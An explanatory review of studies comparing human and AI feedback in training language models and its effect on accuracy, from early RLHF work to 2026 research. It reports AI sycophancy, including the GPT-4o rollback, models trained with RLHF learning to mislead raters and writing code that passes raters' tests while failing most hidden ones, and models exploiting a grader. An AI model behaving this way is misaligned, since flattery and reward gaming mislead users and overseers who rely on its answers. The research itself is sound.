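On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Researchers had sought such an algorithm for decades, though they already had an equally fast one that used randomness. Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) quotes the three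 researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra. They checked the result, simplified it and made the explanation clearer.

None of these projects tried the same problems with and without human involvement, so they can't show how much people improved accuracy. In these projects, human work has moved away from giving hints during the search, and people may next do less of the checking. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which cites the new spanning tree algorithm and solves a related problem about routes through a network, comes with files for Lean, a program that verifies proofs mechanically. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file, but someone still has to check that this statement is the theorem the mathematicians meant.

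## Effects on accuracy of training on human preferences

Preference labels can affect all of a model's later answers, unlike a comment on a single task. People clearly prefer the answers of models trained on such labels. It is harder to establish whether those answers are also correct more often, because the early studies mostly measured success by asking people which answers they liked.

### Early results on summaries, web answers and instructions

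In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They collected 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries and applied RLHF to models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the original posters' summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the posters' summaries. Length explains part of the advantage, and adjusting for it lowered the larger RLHF model's win rate by about five points, to roughly 65%.

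Raters also scored accuracy separately, from 1 to 7, based on whether the post supported what the summary said. A summary with even one small unsupported detail could score no more than 5. The RLHF models were more accurate than the imitating models, but they improved most on coverage, the amount of important information included. Raters sometimes accepted an error when a summary covered more. In one post, a bride worried that shopping for wedding dresses without her mother would make her cry in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary wrongly said she had doubts about trying on dresses, but it also mentioned her trouble with the bridal party. Four of seven raters preferred it to an accurate summary that left out most of her situation.

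The two kinds of model also received unequal amounts of human work. People spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, and Stiennon and colleagues were unable to have people spend as long writing good summaries for the imitating model to learn from. The gain therefore shows that more human work helped, but not that comparisons were the best use of it.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught GPT-3 to search the web and quote passages to support its answers. They used about 6,000 human demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons. The best version generated 64 answers and submitted the one that a reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time. On TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. (The reply "I have no comment" counts as true but not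 informative.) Every version did better than GPT-3, but web access, demonstrations and preferences all contributed to the gain. The researchers measured the separate effect of selecting answers with the reward model only by how often raters preferred the selected answers, which was 68% of the time against a model trained on demonstrations alone. They did not directly test whether the model invented fewer facts, because raters found subtle inventions hard to spot.

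Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give the clearest early evidence on accuracy. About 40 contractors wrote model answers for some 13,000 prompts and ranked outputs for 33,000. Raters preferred the resulting InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. On TruthfulQA, the share of true and informative answers from the largest models depended heavily on the prompt:

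| Prompt | GPT-3 | After training on demonstrations | InstructGPT, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six example questions with answers | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |
| Instruction to say "I have no comment" unless certain | 22.6% | 25.7% | 49.4% |
| Both | 24.2% | 20.6% | 31.5% |

Demonstrations had little effect here, so nearly all of the gain, which ranged from 7 to 44 points, came from the RLHF stage. With the third prompt, 61% of InstructGPT's answers were true, but about half of those gave no useful information.

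InstructGPT may have learned to hedge because the contractors had instructions to reward epistemic humility. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, GPT-3 answered that the pumpkin is a strong magnet. InstructGPT answered that nobody can accurately predict the outcome, then listed some possibilities. It avoided the falsehood but hedged unnecessarily, since the cannonball would almost certainly destroy the pumpkin.

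InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some tests. On DROP, a reading test with questions such as which age group in a town is the second largest, GPT-3 scored 27.5 out of 100 and InstructGPT scored 15.2. Most of that decline happened during training on demonstrations, before any RLHF. When the prompt included a few solved examples, GPT-3 scored 35.3 and InstructGPT scored 33.3, so InstructGPT still had most of GPT-3's ability on this test.

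### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the same model before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, including law school admission, chemistry and wine theory. The average score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. The prompts included solved questions with explanations, so the model without RLHF had examples to follow and lost few points for answering in the wrong format.

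Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. Some changes that look large in percentage terms amount to only a few questions. The fall from 90% to 77% in microeconomics is four questions out of 30, and the rise from 20% to 32% on a mathematics competition is three out of 25. OpenAI did not compare the two versions on written answers, because its method favoured a model that follows instructions. The averages therefore do not reflect any gain or loss on written answers.

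RLHF did greatly improve GPT-4's accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses true statements over appealing false ones. Before RLHF, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test, and afterwards it was much better. OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, so part of the improvement might come from GPT-4 having seen them in training.

GPT-4 also became less well calibrated. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. OpenAI measured this on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Before RLHF, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options closely matched how often they were right, but the match was much worse afterwards.

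The training objective may explain why training on human preferences can make a model's probabilities less reliable without changing its accuracy. Suppose the model's evidence justifies 70% confidence in option B. If raters consistently reward B, training pushes its probability towards 100%, limited only by the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The model still chooses B, so its accuracy doesn't change, but the probability no longer shows how doubtful the answer is. This makes the probabilities less useful for deciding which answers to check.

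### Bringing out what the model already knows

Researchers often interpret results like these as evidence that RLHF mostly brings out knowledge a model acquired in pretraining. This would explain why exam scores barely moved while TruthfulQA scores rose. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text as people would, including their mistakes. When Nakano and colleagues gave GPT-3 example questions and answers and then asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. They call such errors imitative falsehoods because the training objective encourages them. A model may have the facts needed for a better answer, and training on raters' preferences can teach it to favor that answer. When an exam prompt includes solved examples, the model is already trying to answer correctly before RLHF, so RLHF has less to change.

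The 64,832 comparisons in the summarisation study contain too little information to teach a model a wide range of facts. Each choice between two outputs carries at most one bit, so together they carry at most about 8 kilobytes, as much as 1,300 words of plain text. That may be enough, though, to tell a model which kinds of answer people want, out of those it can already give. RLHF for the largest InstructGPT also took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

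InstructGPT could write a story in French about a time-travelling frog, although more than 96% of its RLHF data was in English. GPT-3 responded to the same prompt by writing more story prompts. InstructGPT seems to have learned from the labels to carry out the request, but it can hardly have learned French from them.

Human training data can also teach new skills. A pretrained GPT-3 could not have used WebGPT's browser, because it had never seen the commands. It learned them from demonstrations, each showing a whole sequence of actions. The comparisons then helped select among the answers it could already produce.

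### Written comments in place of rankings

A written comment carries more information than a ranking, since it can say what is wrong and how to fix it. Scheurer and colleagues turned such comments into training data in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022). Their method has four steps:

1. A person comments on the model's first output.
2. The model writes several revisions with the comment in view.
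3. A scoring function picks the revision that best follows the comment.
4. Further training makes the model produce such outputs from the original request alone.

With only 100 human comments, this method brought GPT-3 to roughly human level at summarising, but it depends on a model that can use comments. When asked to remove offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time, while versions with 6.7 billion parameters or fewer stayed below 9%. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored 35.6%, so training on preferences had not made it better at this kind of revision.

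The follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), used about 5,000 comments. Training on the revised summaries worked better than training on summaries written by people, and combining comments with comparisons worked better than either alone. These results again measure how much people liked the summaries.

Chen and colleagues (2023) applied the method to code and measured its effect on accuracy. People explained what was wrong with faulty Python programs, a model repaired them, and the researchers trained a 6.1-billion-parameter code model on the repairs. Its success rate on a single attempt at basic programming problems rose by 10 percentage points, or 38% in relative terms. It gained less from training on repairs written by people, perhaps because model-written repairs look more like the code it already writes. But the researchers kept only repairs that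 passed unit tests, so the gain comes from both the human explanations and the tests.

### What raters reward by mistake

Preference training can lower accuracy if raters reward features of an answer that don't depend on its being correct. In *Human feedback is not gold standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo varied how assertively a model wrote and asked people to mark factual errors. Raters underestimated the errors in assertive answers. Overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factual mistakes. There were early signs that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

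Raters also tend to favour answers that agree with them. In *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that all five AI assistants they tested were sycophantic across several kinds of task, telling users what they wanted to hear at the expense of the truth. In existing preference data, raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

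In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. The company later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. Small trials before the release had suggested that users liked the new version, so measuring its popularity could not have revealed the fault. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

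### Wrong answers that are harder to detect

In the experiment with the invented figures on open-access journals, Wen and colleagues also measured whether RLHF made people worse at judging answers. They used two models with about 7 billion parameters each. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs for APPS problems.

Researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for coding, so they rewarded the coding model if its program passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

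| Task and source of the reward | Raters' error rate, before → after RLHF | Share of wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance. To see the effect on a user, suppose half of a model's answers are right and a rater accepts 80% of those. If the rater also accepts 41% of the wrong ones, about 66% of all accepted answers are right. If the rater accepts 65% of the wrong ones, that share falls to about 55%, although the model's accuracy is unchanged.

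Programs written after RLHF were harder to check because they had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Raters could no longer find the mistakes by reading, so they relied on their own tests. In one case, the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full test suite but failed the rater's first test. The one written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the suite, but it passed every test the rater wrote, so the rater approved it. Carelessness doesn't explain the raters' errors, since they spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

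In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for correct answers. The models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. The harm therefore seems to come from errors in the reward, and reinforcement learning can improve accuracy when the reward tracks correctness.

The setting was unusually favourable to this effect. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read closely in the three minutes the raters had. According to the researchers' list of training inputs, the reward model for arguments was given the question, the options and the argument, but not the passage. If so, it could reward arguments only for sounding right. The coding reward also stood in for human judgement, although it matched the raters' verdicts almost as well as they matched each other's. The experiment shows that preference training can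 make errors harder to find, but the effect may be quite different in size in a large commercial model with better rewards.

### Better raters, more time and more help

Using better raters may not solve the problem, because raters can agree and still be wrong if an argument fools all of them. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters closely and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Those raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Wen and colleagues had also screened their raters, keeping 35 of 45 for the questions and 10 of 20 for the programs, and they paid more for correct verdicts.

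More time should help raters check answers. The correct answers in the question set come from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit, so people can answer these questions if they read properly. However, time alone may not be enough when people make the labels, because raters also need access to the evidence. The judgements of arguments in the first row of the table also came from people without a time limit, yet the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose by 24 points.

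Developers can make evidence easier for raters to use. WebGPT did this by quoting its sources, since a rater can check whether a source supports a claim more easily than whether the claim is true. Nakano and colleagues expect this to produce more accurate labels and more agreement between raters. But it also rewards a model for picking sources that raters will find convincing. When asked whether making a wish brings success, WebGPT relied on an unreliable source and answered that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". Its citations made such answers look more authoritative. Developers can also give raters criticisms written by another model, which partly automates the feedback.

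### Learning from users' reactions

People who use a model for their own work may notice errors that a hired rater would miss, because they know what they asked for and often try out the answer. Their reactions also cost the developer almost nothing to collect. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such reactions could replace preference labels, using WildChat, a large public collection of conversations between people and chatbots.

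In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no opinion on the previous answer, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. The researchers read some of the neutral messages, and 86% of those they read were new requests unrelated to the answer.

They had a language model sort the reactions into five levels and discarded the neutral ones. The rest received a score from 1 to 4: rejecting the answer, correcting an error, continuing with a relevant question, and expressing satisfaction. This left about 186,000 examples. The reward model learned to estimate the probability that a reaction lies above each level, and its score for an answer is

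R = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

For example, an answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 scores 2.6. This model needs only a single answer and a reaction to it, whereas a Bradley-Terry model needs a choice between two answers.

The larger version, with 8 billion parameters, did worse than most conventional reward models on RewardBench, a standard test, scoring 86.0% against the best competitor's 95.1%. But it beat all eight competitors on the hard part of RM-Bench, scoring 69.7% against at most 62.8%. That test measures whether a reward model picks the factually right answer despite misleading style or length. As an explanation, Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain about long but wrong answers, which can win over hired raters. The competitors build on older language models, however, so the training data may not explain the whole lead. Peng and colleagues also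 used their reward model to train a language model and report improvements in mathematics, following instructions and creative writing.

The signal is sensitive to small amounts of noise. Users often complain when a model rightly refuses a harmful request, and the researchers corrected 572 labels based on such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. Without these corrections, the smaller reward model's accuracy at recognising justified refusals fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. It had learned to penalise refusals in general. Reward models also did better when the same number of examples came from ten times as many users.

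Users' corrections often name a specific error, unlike the thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o case. But if a user believes a wrong answer and asks a relevant follow-up question, this method records the exchange as positive and rewards the error.

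## Human labels against AI labels in preference training

Users' reactions cost a developer little, but they still come from people. A language model can supply the preference labels instead. Studies that compare the two sources mostly find little difference, but nearly all of them measure preference, as judged by people or models, rather than correctness.

### Written principles in place of labels

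In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label any answer as harmful. They started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not cautious. For example, it recommended an app when a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi.

In the first stage, the model corrected its own answers. When prompted to identify what was harmful about the wifi answer, it wrote that acting on it would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. It then advised against the idea when prompted to rewrite the answer. The model revised each answer four times, each time following one of 16 written principles picked at random. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions.

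In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate model chose between them using another randomly chosen principle. One principle favours the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". These choices replaced the human labels for harmlessness, and the rest of the procedure was ordinary RLHF.

People still wrote the principles, the worked examples in the prompts, and 42,496 of the 182,831 requests meant to provoke harmful answers. They also made all 135,296 comparisons of which answer was more helpful. AI labels, guided by a page of text, replaced human labels only for harm, and the reward model learned from both.

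Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and about as helpful. It also almost never dodged sensitive questions. But the human and AI labels were produced with different aims. The people who supplied the older human labels had often rewarded evasive answers, while the crowdworkers in the final test were told to prefer answers that engaged with the request and explained any objection. The comparison shows that being able to rewrite the instructions is useful, but not that a model judges harm better than people given the same instructions.

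Bai and colleagues found that the model's comments on its own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were still generally less harmful. For large models, asking directly for a revision, without the comment, worked about as well. Too much training against the AI labels led the model to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to provocative requests.

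Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour the company wants, whereas the previous one listed separate principles. Claude uses the document to generate training data for later models, including conversations in which the constitution matters, answers that follow it and rankings of possible answers. Only the rankings correspond to the AI labels of 2022. People remain responsible for the constitution itself. Anthropic's announcement does not include measurements of how this affects accuracy.

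### People and a model label the same pairs

Because Bai and colleagues combined human and AI labels, they could not tell which worked better. Lee and colleagues compared the two by training one reward model on existing human labels and another on labels from Google's PaLM 2 L for the same pairs of answers. They did this for summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless ones. All the models they trained were PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller version of PaLM 2.

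For summaries, the labelling prompt defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as instructions for human raters do. The labeller explained which summary was better before choosing one. The helpfulness prompt asked only for the more helpful and honest reply. The harmlessness prompt gave two worked examples, and the labeller picked the more harmful reply.

With the best prompts, the AI labeller agreed with the human label on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. More guidance did not always help, since adding eight worked examples to the detailed summary prompt lowered agreement from 77% to 70%. People agree with each other on 73 to 77% of summary pairs, but that range isn't quite comparable with the labeller's 78%, which comes only from pairs on which the human rater was very confident.

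People then compared the trained models' answers. The baseline is the same small model before reinforcement learning, and the figures in brackets are adjusted for answer length.

| Comparison | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, helpful replies |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against baseline | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human labels against baseline | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |
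| AI labels from a labeller of the same size, against baseline | 68% (59%) | not tested |
| Direct scoring by a model of the same size, against baseline | 74% (65%) | 66% |

For harmlessness, raters judged each reply separately. They called 64% of the baseline's replies harmless, 76% with human labels and 88% with AI labels.

None of these figures measures accuracy. In the closest test, Lee and colleagues had annotators rank 70 pairs of summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence. They found no significant difference between the model trained on human labels and the one trained on AI labels, but 70 pairs could reveal only a large difference. Both models made mistakes. The one trained on human labels stated that a poster was 20 years old, which the post did not mention. The one trained on AI labels gave the price of a used gaming computer as 7,000kr, when the poster had paid 5,000kr for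 it and about 2,000kr for a monitor.

The reward model trained on human labels correctly predicted human preferences on 79% of new pairs of summaries, compared with 74% for the one trained on AI labels. AI labels from a simpler prompt produced a more accurate reward model (78%) than those from the detailed prompt, but people preferred the summaries from the detailed-prompt version 59% of the time. This fits the theoretical point that where a reward model's errors fall matters more than how many it makes.

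### A labeller no larger than the model it trains

As a labeller, PaLM 2 XS agreed with people on only 63% of summary pairs. For 56% of pairs, it chose the same position, nearly always the second, when the summaries were swapped. Averaging the probabilities over both orders recovers some information. Suppose the labeller gives summary B a probability of 0.9 when B comes second and 0.3 when B comes first. It has picked the second summary both times, but B's average is (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6, so the label favours B.

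Raters still preferred the model trained on such labels to the baseline 68% of the time. The rate was 71% for the model trained on the large labeller's labels, but the difference was not significant and disappeared after the adjustment for length.

For direct scoring, which uses no reward model, the small model gave each score from 1 to 10 a probability, and the reward was the average,

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

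rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. If the model thinks 7 and 8 equally likely, the average is 7.5. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to those trained with a reward model and a labeller of the same size 60% of the time. One likely reason is that a reward model learns from the starting model's answers and becomes less reliable as training changes them.

In the helpfulness test, training started from the same model that scored the replies, so no stronger model was involved. The 66% win rate must therefore come either from the model's ability to judge replies better than it writes them, or from raters liking something other than quality.

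### When the starting data come from a weak teacher

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that many reported gains from AI feedback may come from switching to a stronger model as the source of training data, rather than from preference training itself. Developers of open models often trained first on answers written by GPT-3.5, then on preference labels from GPT-4, a stronger model.

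As a control, they trained models on GPT-4's own answers to the same prompts, with no preference labels. They compared this with a pipeline that trained first on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and then on GPT-4's preference labels for the other 90%. Using more answers in the first stage would have added little. They ran the comparison on several open models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi, and repeated it with Claude in place of GPT-4.

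AI feedback improved models first trained on GPT-3.5's answers, often by more than 10 percentage points of win rate. But for every model, training only on answers from GPT-4 or Claude worked as well or better. When GPT-4 or Claude supplied both the answers for the first stage of training and the preference labels, the labels brought little or no further gain.

They illustrate the reason with a simulation with 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Preference labels can only reward the best of what the student already produces, so the student improves but stays below the teacher. A student that copies the teacher's answers gets close to the teacher's level.

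Sharma and colleagues caution against applying this to human feedback. People who have to write thousands of answers may not write very good ones, but they can often recognise a better answer. For models, comparing two answers may take more effort than writing one, because it means reading both. A developer whose model is already the strongest also has no better model to copy.

The measure was again a win rate, with GPT-4 or Claude comparing the models' answers to 805 instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model. The judge had also supplied the preference labels, which should have favoured preference training. But it may also have favoured models trained to write like it, so the advantage of imitation could be smaller than it looks.

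The objection applies to part of Lee and colleagues' results. They trained their summarization baseline on the Reddit posters' own summaries, which are weak examples, and did not try training it on PaLM 2 L's summaries. Imitating PaLM 2 L might have produced some of the 71% win rate. The objection does not affect the tie between human and AI labels, because both models started from the same baseline. It also does not affect the result in which the model scored its own replies, because there was no stronger model to imitate.

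### Biases of judge models

A judge's random mistakes add noise to the labels, which more labels can average out. A systematic bias is worse because training reinforces it. One such bias is favouring an answer for its position, which developers can at least detect by swapping the two answers and checking whether the judge picks the same position again. This bias depends strongly on the size of the judge. PaLM 2 L picked the same position both times for 18% of pairs, usually the first. The mid-sized PaLM 2 S did so for 21% and XS for 56%, and both leaned towards the second.

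Reasoning before judging made the labels somewhat better in Lee and colleagues' summary task, but Bai and colleagues found that a judge that had argued for one answer then gave it a probability close to 100%. Models trained on these labels learned more extreme behaviour. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better, because the reward model still learned which answer was preferable without learning to expect a large difference.

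Averaging repeated AI judgements doesn't necessarily help either. Lee and colleagues averaged the verdicts from 16 randomly sampled explanations, and agreement with people fell from 78% to between 73% and 76%, depending on how much randomness they allowed. They suspect the sampled explanations were worse than the single most probable one.

AI judges may also favour answers that resemble their own, as GPT-4 and Claude may have done in the comparisons by Sharma and colleagues. How much this would harm training depends on where the answers come from. If one model wrote both, a preference for its style gives neither an advantage. If a person wrote one of them, the label may be wrong in the cases where the model could have learned from the human answer. Swapping the order of the answers would not reveal this bias, and a second judge would help only if it did not share it.

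Human answers can still be better than a model's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI grades models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

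### Written comments from a stronger model

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied tasks whose output only a scarce expert can judge well. A weaker grader scores answers during training. When the grader stops being reliable, the expert comments on new answers, and the researchers use the comments to improve the grader. The expert in these experiments was a version of Claude Opus, so the results concern AI feedback.

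They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. In each case, the grader was the same model as the one in training. They measured success as

gap recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

where the best score comes from training directly on the expert's grades, which took on the order of 100,000 of them.

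| How the grader learned | Qwen3-8B, stories | Claude Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Only a general grading prompt | 8% | 39% |
| A scoring guide based on the expert's comments, placed in the prompt | up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert grades | about 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's comments and scores | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

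Adding the expert's teaching to the prompt helped Qwen but gave Haiku no advantage over a general grading prompt. Haiku was already a much better grader, and the general prompt may have been enough to elicit its existing ability. Fine-tuning on the comments closed the whole gap for Haiku, so a stronger model can still learn from them.

The expert's comments mattered more than the scores. When the Qwen grader learned only from the scores, the model in training learned to exploit it within 200 steps. A grader that learned only from the comments did as well as one that learned from both. Written comments can therefore make the reward harder to exploit, which more scores alone may not do.

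The amounts of feedback would be large for a person to provide. Even the prompt-based method for Qwen used about 3,000 expert grades, which would take a person 500 hours at ten minutes each. A human expert might also be less consistent than Opus, whose repeated scores for the same story varied by about 4 or 5 points out of 100. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. The expert that taught the grader also gave the final scores, so the gap recovered measures agreement with Opus rather than accuracy.

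### Sending only hard cases to people

Even when human and AI labels are about equally good on average, a mixture could beat either one if people label the pairs the model gets wrong. Just adding more labels is not enough. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both sets of labels for the summary task, the result beat the baseline in 71% of comparisons, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that was not significant.

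A cheaper plan is to have the model label every pair and send people only those whose AI labels seem uncertain. Lee and colleagues estimated that a label for a summary pair cost $0.06 from GPT-4 and $0.67 from a person. If people relabeled the 18% of pairs for which PaLM 2 L's preference changed when the order of the summaries was reversed, the average cost would be $0.06 + 0.18 × $0.67, or about $0.18 per pair. That is roughly a quarter of the cost of using human labels throughout.

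The saving is worthwhile only if the judge is unsure about the pairs it gets wrong. A judge that prefers its own style could be confident and wrong, and those pairs would never reach a person. Ye and Benton tested a related idea, choosing which answers the expert should comment on. They tried the answers whose repeated grades varied most, and those on which the grader and the expert disagreed most. Neither method produced a better grader than picking at random. But they selected only a few examples for a prompt, from a pool of about 100, so the plan might still work with thousands of labels.

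### Human labels that guide a model's labels

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, use people to find the reward model's weak spots and leave most of the labelling there to language models. Their starting material was 40 million pairs of answers from public datasets, many with labels of doubtful quality. The process repeats three steps:

1. People label a small set of pairs carefully. The current reward model, trained on AI labels, tries to predict these human labels.
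2. For every human-labelled pair, the software looks for similar pairs in the unchecked data. It takes eight if the reward model chose wrongly. If the reward model gave the human choice a probability p above 0.5, it takes 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a confident correct choice with p = 0.9 adds only one.
3. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

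After eight rounds, which covered about a million pairs, the system processed the remaining data without people. It kept existing labels that the reward model agreed with and sent the others to the language models. In the end it kept 26 million pairs. Flipping the labels of the discarded pairs and adding them back improved the reward model further, which suggests that many public labels were reversed.

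The resulting reward models are better at recognising both correct answers and popular ones. On a benchmark that checks choices against objectively correct answers, one with 8 billion parameters scored 83.4%, while the best earlier open reward model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, scored 64.4%. The earlier model also relied heavily on style. On a different test, it picked the right answer 92% of the time when style favoured that answer and 54% of the time when style favoured the wrong one. The new model scored 97% and 87%.

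To see what people contributed, Liu and colleagues repeated the first round with different labellers. Filtering the new data with language models alone raised the average score on reward-model benchmarks by 0.1 points, while filtering with human labels raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using the models alone.

A second experiment shows that the tools mattered as much as the people:

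| What the human labellers had | Score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a model's notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a detailed protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The labellers worked on three different data sets, and the difference in data alone changed scores by up to 0.6 points, so unaided people may have added nothing. People with tools could look up a claim or have an assistant run a program. Liu and colleagues didn't give the language models the same search engines and protocol, so it is unclear how much of the 3.2 points requires a person. The experiment mainly shows that labels improve when the labeller checks the answer instead of just reading it.

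### Models that help people find mistakes

Another way to combine the two is for a model to point out possible errors and a person to decide which are real. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to do the model's part. OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used RLHF to train the critic to write critiques like those they ranked highly. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could judge whether a critique had found it.

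The code in one answer was supposed to open files only from the folder "/safedir". It checked whether the file's path started with those characters, so a file in a folder called "/safedir2" would also pass. CriticGPT pointed out this weakness and suggested a safer comparison.

For the test, contractors wrote their own critiques of code with bugs that others had inserted. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and took about 50 minutes per critique. CriticGPT still caught many more of the bugs. Raters preferred its critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on ChatGPT's own errors. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries and to the difficulty of the bugs.

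This is the opposite of the result of the self-repair experiment, in which people explained failed programs better than GPT-4 did. The task was different, since the people in that experiment already knew that the program had failed its tests and had the error message. CriticGPT had also been trained on the same kind of inserted bug. But the contractors had tried to insert bugs that an earlier critic sometimes missed, which should have made the test harder for CriticGPT.

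CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. When contractors started from its comments, they often deleted some, and less often added their own. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone but made fewer false claims, and their critiques were more complete than those of people working alone. They mainly contributed by rejecting bad suggestions, which takes less effort than finding every bug. Contractors also usually scored their own critiques higher than independent raters did.

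The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless, mostly in tasks that did not involve code. Correcting such labels should make a reward model more accurate, but McAleese and colleagues measured the quality of the critiques, not the accuracy of a model trained on the corrected labels.

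## Step labels and rubrics written by experts and by models

A preference label covers a whole answer, so it doesn't show which parts were good or bad. Experts can give more specific feedback by judging each step of a worked solution or writing a rubric for grading the answer. Both take a lot of expert time, and researchers have tried to automate them. They have studied step labels mostly in mathematics, where a program can usually check the final answer. Rubrics are more useful for questions without a simple check, such as medical ones.

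### Step labels from people

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues tested whether step labels help on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. People read a model's solution next to the correct one and marked the first major mistake. Steps before the mistake were labelled correct and the rest incorrect. This gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

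Two reward models then helped choose among 96 solutions to each problem, all from the same language model. Of the chosen answers, 14.8% were wrong with the reward model trained only on final answers, and 14.1% with the one also trained on step labels. Among solutions with the right answer, 4.4% and 3.5% respectively had a reasoning mistake, too small a difference to tell the models apart given how much the raters disagreed.

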